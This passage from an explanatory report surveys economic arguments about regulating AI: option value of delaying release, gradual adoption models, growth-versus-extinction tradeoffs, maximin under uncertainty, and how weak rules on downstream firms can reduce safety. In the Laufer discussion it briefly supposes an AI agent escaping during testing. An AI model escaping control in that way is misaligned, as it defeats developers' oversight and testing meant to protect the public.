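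These figures count only people alive now. If they also counted everyone who would never be born because of extinction, the harm would be large enough to justify almost any cost of preventing it. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on this reasoning, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They also think governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

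### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible decision should meet a stricter test than an ordinary one. They considered whether to develop an area of wilderness. A developer who waits a year can still build, but one who builds now can't restore the wilderness after learning that it was more valuable. Waiting has value even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks, because it keeps a choice open.

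Suppose a company could release an AI model's files to everyone, and users would gain $2 billion a year for ten years. There is a 10% chance that the model would also help criminals do $5 billion of damage a year, and a year of testing would reveal whether it would.

- Releasing it now is worth $15 billion on average, which is $20 billion of benefits minus a 10% chance of $50 billion of damage.
- Waiting a year is worth $16.2 billion, which is a 90% chance of nine years of benefits.

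An immediate release passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is better. If the company could withdraw the AI model as soon as a problem emerged during the year, an immediate release would be worth $17.7 billion and there would be no reason to wait. If testing took three years, waiting would be worth only $12.6 billion.

The argument depends on people learning enough during the delay. Nobody knows how much testers would learn about a frontier model in an extra year, and their findings can go out of date, as may have happened with the laboratory trial of 153 novices.

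Delay can cause irreversible harm too. A patient who dies a month before a new drug arrives does not benefit from it. If a rule postpones faster economic growth by a year, the economy may stay a year behind where it would have been. These losses belong in the calculation, even though they are hard to see.

Laws can also be hard to reverse, as the slow effort to amend the GDPR shows, so a legislature may have its own reason to wait. This is the Collingridge dilemma again. In response, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments build the capacity to govern AI now. For instance, hiring people who can test frontier models would be useful whether or not a legislature later gave them the power to block one.

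### Forty years to full adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. They imagine an economy with many industries, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If the flaw emerges, every industry using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back.

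In the model's main case, the damage from a disaster is greater than what the new technology produces, and society learns about the risk simply by watching whether a disaster happens. Suppose people start with a 20% belief that the technology is flawed, and that a flawed technology would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, that belief should fall to about 8%. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up adoption as confidence grows.

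Acemoglu and Lensman worked through an example in which half of the industries using a new technology could not switch back, and the damage was between one and five times what an industry produced. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raised annual economic growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raised growth to 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because they assume that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay matters less. When they instead assume that the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

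Private firms in this economy adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong industries first. For example, a social media company could profit from AI that floods a country with disinformation, even though this would severely damage democracy. A tax on each industry's use of the technology could correct this, but officials would need to know the likely damage in every industry. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries for a time and leave the rest alone. The EU's AI Act also singles out high-risk uses, but it allows them under extra requirements.

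Nobody has measured whether damage rises in step with ability. The assumption is plausible for cyberattacks, since the skills that help an AI agent repair software also help it break in. The numbers in the example are largely guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, which was about 10%, and they acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about such values.

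Much also depends on their assumption that society learns at the same speed however many industries use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, a slow start teaches them less, and some early experiments would be worth the risk. The July incidents suggest that people can learn a good deal before wide adoption, because both happened in laboratories. But the technology in their model has either one fixed flaw or none, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months. Twenty trouble-free years with today's systems would be little evidence that a much more capable successor was safe.

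The economist Joshua Gans, using another economic model, finds instead that remedies applied after harm occurs, especially liability, outperform advance restrictions in many cases. The two results are compatible if liability works best for harms that a company can pay for and advance rules work best for the rest.

### Growth, extinction and longer lives

Acemoglu and Lensman leave out human extinction, which is irreversible. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) compares ordinary growth of 2% a year with AI that raises growth to 10% but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. He calculates the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

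The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

| Gamma | Highest acceptable chance of extinction | If AI also halves the death rate |
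|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At higher values of gamma, no amount of money can raise well-being above a fixed limit, so even infinite income would justify a risk of only 7.1% when gamma is 2 and 2.6% when it is 3. Someone who is already comfortable would gain little from becoming a thousand times richer and could lose their life. Poorer people gain more from each extra dollar, so Jones expects them to be more willing to accept the risk.

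Longer lives change the answer because they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction. In the last column of the table, AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. People then accept some risk of dying now in return for a lower risk every year afterwards, and this benefit does not shrink as they get richer.

The assumption about death rates therefore matters more than the one about growth. The experts' median estimate of 10% is too high to accept in the middle column if gamma is 2 or 3, but well below the limit in the last column. Two people who agree on that estimate could reach opposite conclusions if only one expects AI to double human lifespans. AI has not yet had such an effect, so there are no measurements of it. Jones takes the value of life and normal growth from real data, but deliberately chose a 10% growth rate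 that favors AI.

Giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In the infinite-income case, it lowers the acceptable risk to about 3% or less when gamma is 2 or 3 and lifespans stay the same, because more of the future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the same weighting raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because future people would live longer too. A figure that high is hard to take seriously as advice, but it shows how much the assumption about lifespans matters.

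Jones also worked out a simpler case in which people choose how long to use a dangerous AI. They should keep using it while the yearly growth it provides, divided by the yearly risk of extinction, exceeds the value of a year of life measured in years of spending. In the United States that value is about six. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the ratio is ten, so they should start. If gamma is 1, they should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk of 2%, the ratio is five, so they should not start. Jones calls both rates of risk "completely made up", and nobody can currently distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

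A government rarely faces a choice between using AI forever and never using it. If AI would halve the death rate, a year's delay would cause additional deaths equal to about 0.5% of the population. Judged only by deaths, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points. For a 30-day test, the threshold would be about 0.04 points. People who expect enormous medical benefits from AI could therefore reject a long pause and still support a short test.

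Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI while safety research lowers the risk, but his calculations don't include this. A later extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added the option to pause. After a correction to its code in August 2025, its results included cases where a pause was best. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is much worse, so they would accept less risk than his table suggests.

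### Guarding against the worst case

Thierer rejects the precautionary principle because few developers could prove in advance that an invention is harmless. Sunstein objects more fundamentally in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing. Releasing a powerful AI model might lead to a catastrophe, but holding it back might delay a cure, so the principle forbids both.

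Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, still thinks governments can act sensibly when they don't know the probabilities, and that knowing the range of possible costs and benefits is sometimes enough. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. But they can't use this method to decide if a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more.

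The "maximin" strategy that Arbel and colleagues recommend for AI is meant for cases where one option could end in disaster and no one knows how likely that is. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea how likely each result is should take the second option, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

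AI is a harder case because the potential gains are so large. Sunstein describes a technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin would require banning it, which seems foolish. A government that paid to remove every conceivable catastrophe could also run out of money for much likelier dangers. Scholars once applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

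He would still guard against the worst case if it were far worse than the worst result of the alternative, the two options offered fairly similar gains, and the precaution did not itself cause very large losses. He considers strong protective measures reasonable where a real catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if governments then take too many precautions. He names AI as one possible case.

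Sunstein's conclusion depends on how much the precaution would cost, which economists can at least estimate. Testing and audits for a few developers fit his conditions fairly well, because they seem to cost little compared with the developers' budgets if delays are short. An indefinite pause is a poor fit because it could sacrifice most of AI's benefits. His argument also applies only when nobody can put useful probabilities on the danger, which he admits is rare. Someone confident that the risk was below one in a million would have little reason to follow maximin.

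### When a weak rule is worse than none

All these calculations assume that a rule makes AI safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a rule could make it less safe. In the paper's economic model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and puts some effort into making it safe. Another company then adapts the system for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

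The table shows a simple version in which the companies split the revenue equally and have the same costs. Safety is on an arbitrary scale, and "profit" is each company's share of the revenue minus its spending on safety.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by adapting company | Safety of product | Developer's profit | Adapting company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
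| Product must reach 0.49; only the adapting company is responsible | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and product must reach 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company adds some safety because it earns a share of the extra revenue. Once the law makes the adapting company responsible for reaching a safety level of 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety because the adapting company must make up the difference. The adapting company does the minimum because every further improvement has become expensive. The product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule, and the developer keeps almost all the profit.

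In this example, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A requirement of 0.5 or more cannot, because it is at least as strict as the level the companies would have reached without it. The best result comes from binding both companies. Each would like the other to spend more on safety but cannot trust it to do so, and the law can require both to. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

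The result suggests a risk in regulating the uses of AI but not the underlying models, as Ng would. But it applies only if the rule is weak and covers only the company adapting the model. Most frontier proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act, instead put duties on developers. Laufer and colleagues found that regulating only the developer improved safety slightly in one of their examples.

Their conclusion depends on the assumption that one company's safety work can replace the other's. That may be true of inaccurate medical advice, which either a developer or a hospital software company could test for and correct. It is much less plausible for an agent that escapes during testing, because no customer has the system yet. Developers may also have reasons to keep spending on safety that the calculation leaves out, such as their reputation and the threat of lawsuits.

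Laufer and colleagues found the same effect in simulations that included an AI system's performance as well as its safety, but they did not study real companies. To test the idea, researchers would need to know what developers spent on safety before and after a government regulated only the companies that use their systems. The EU cannot provide a clean test, because its AI Act also regulates developers.
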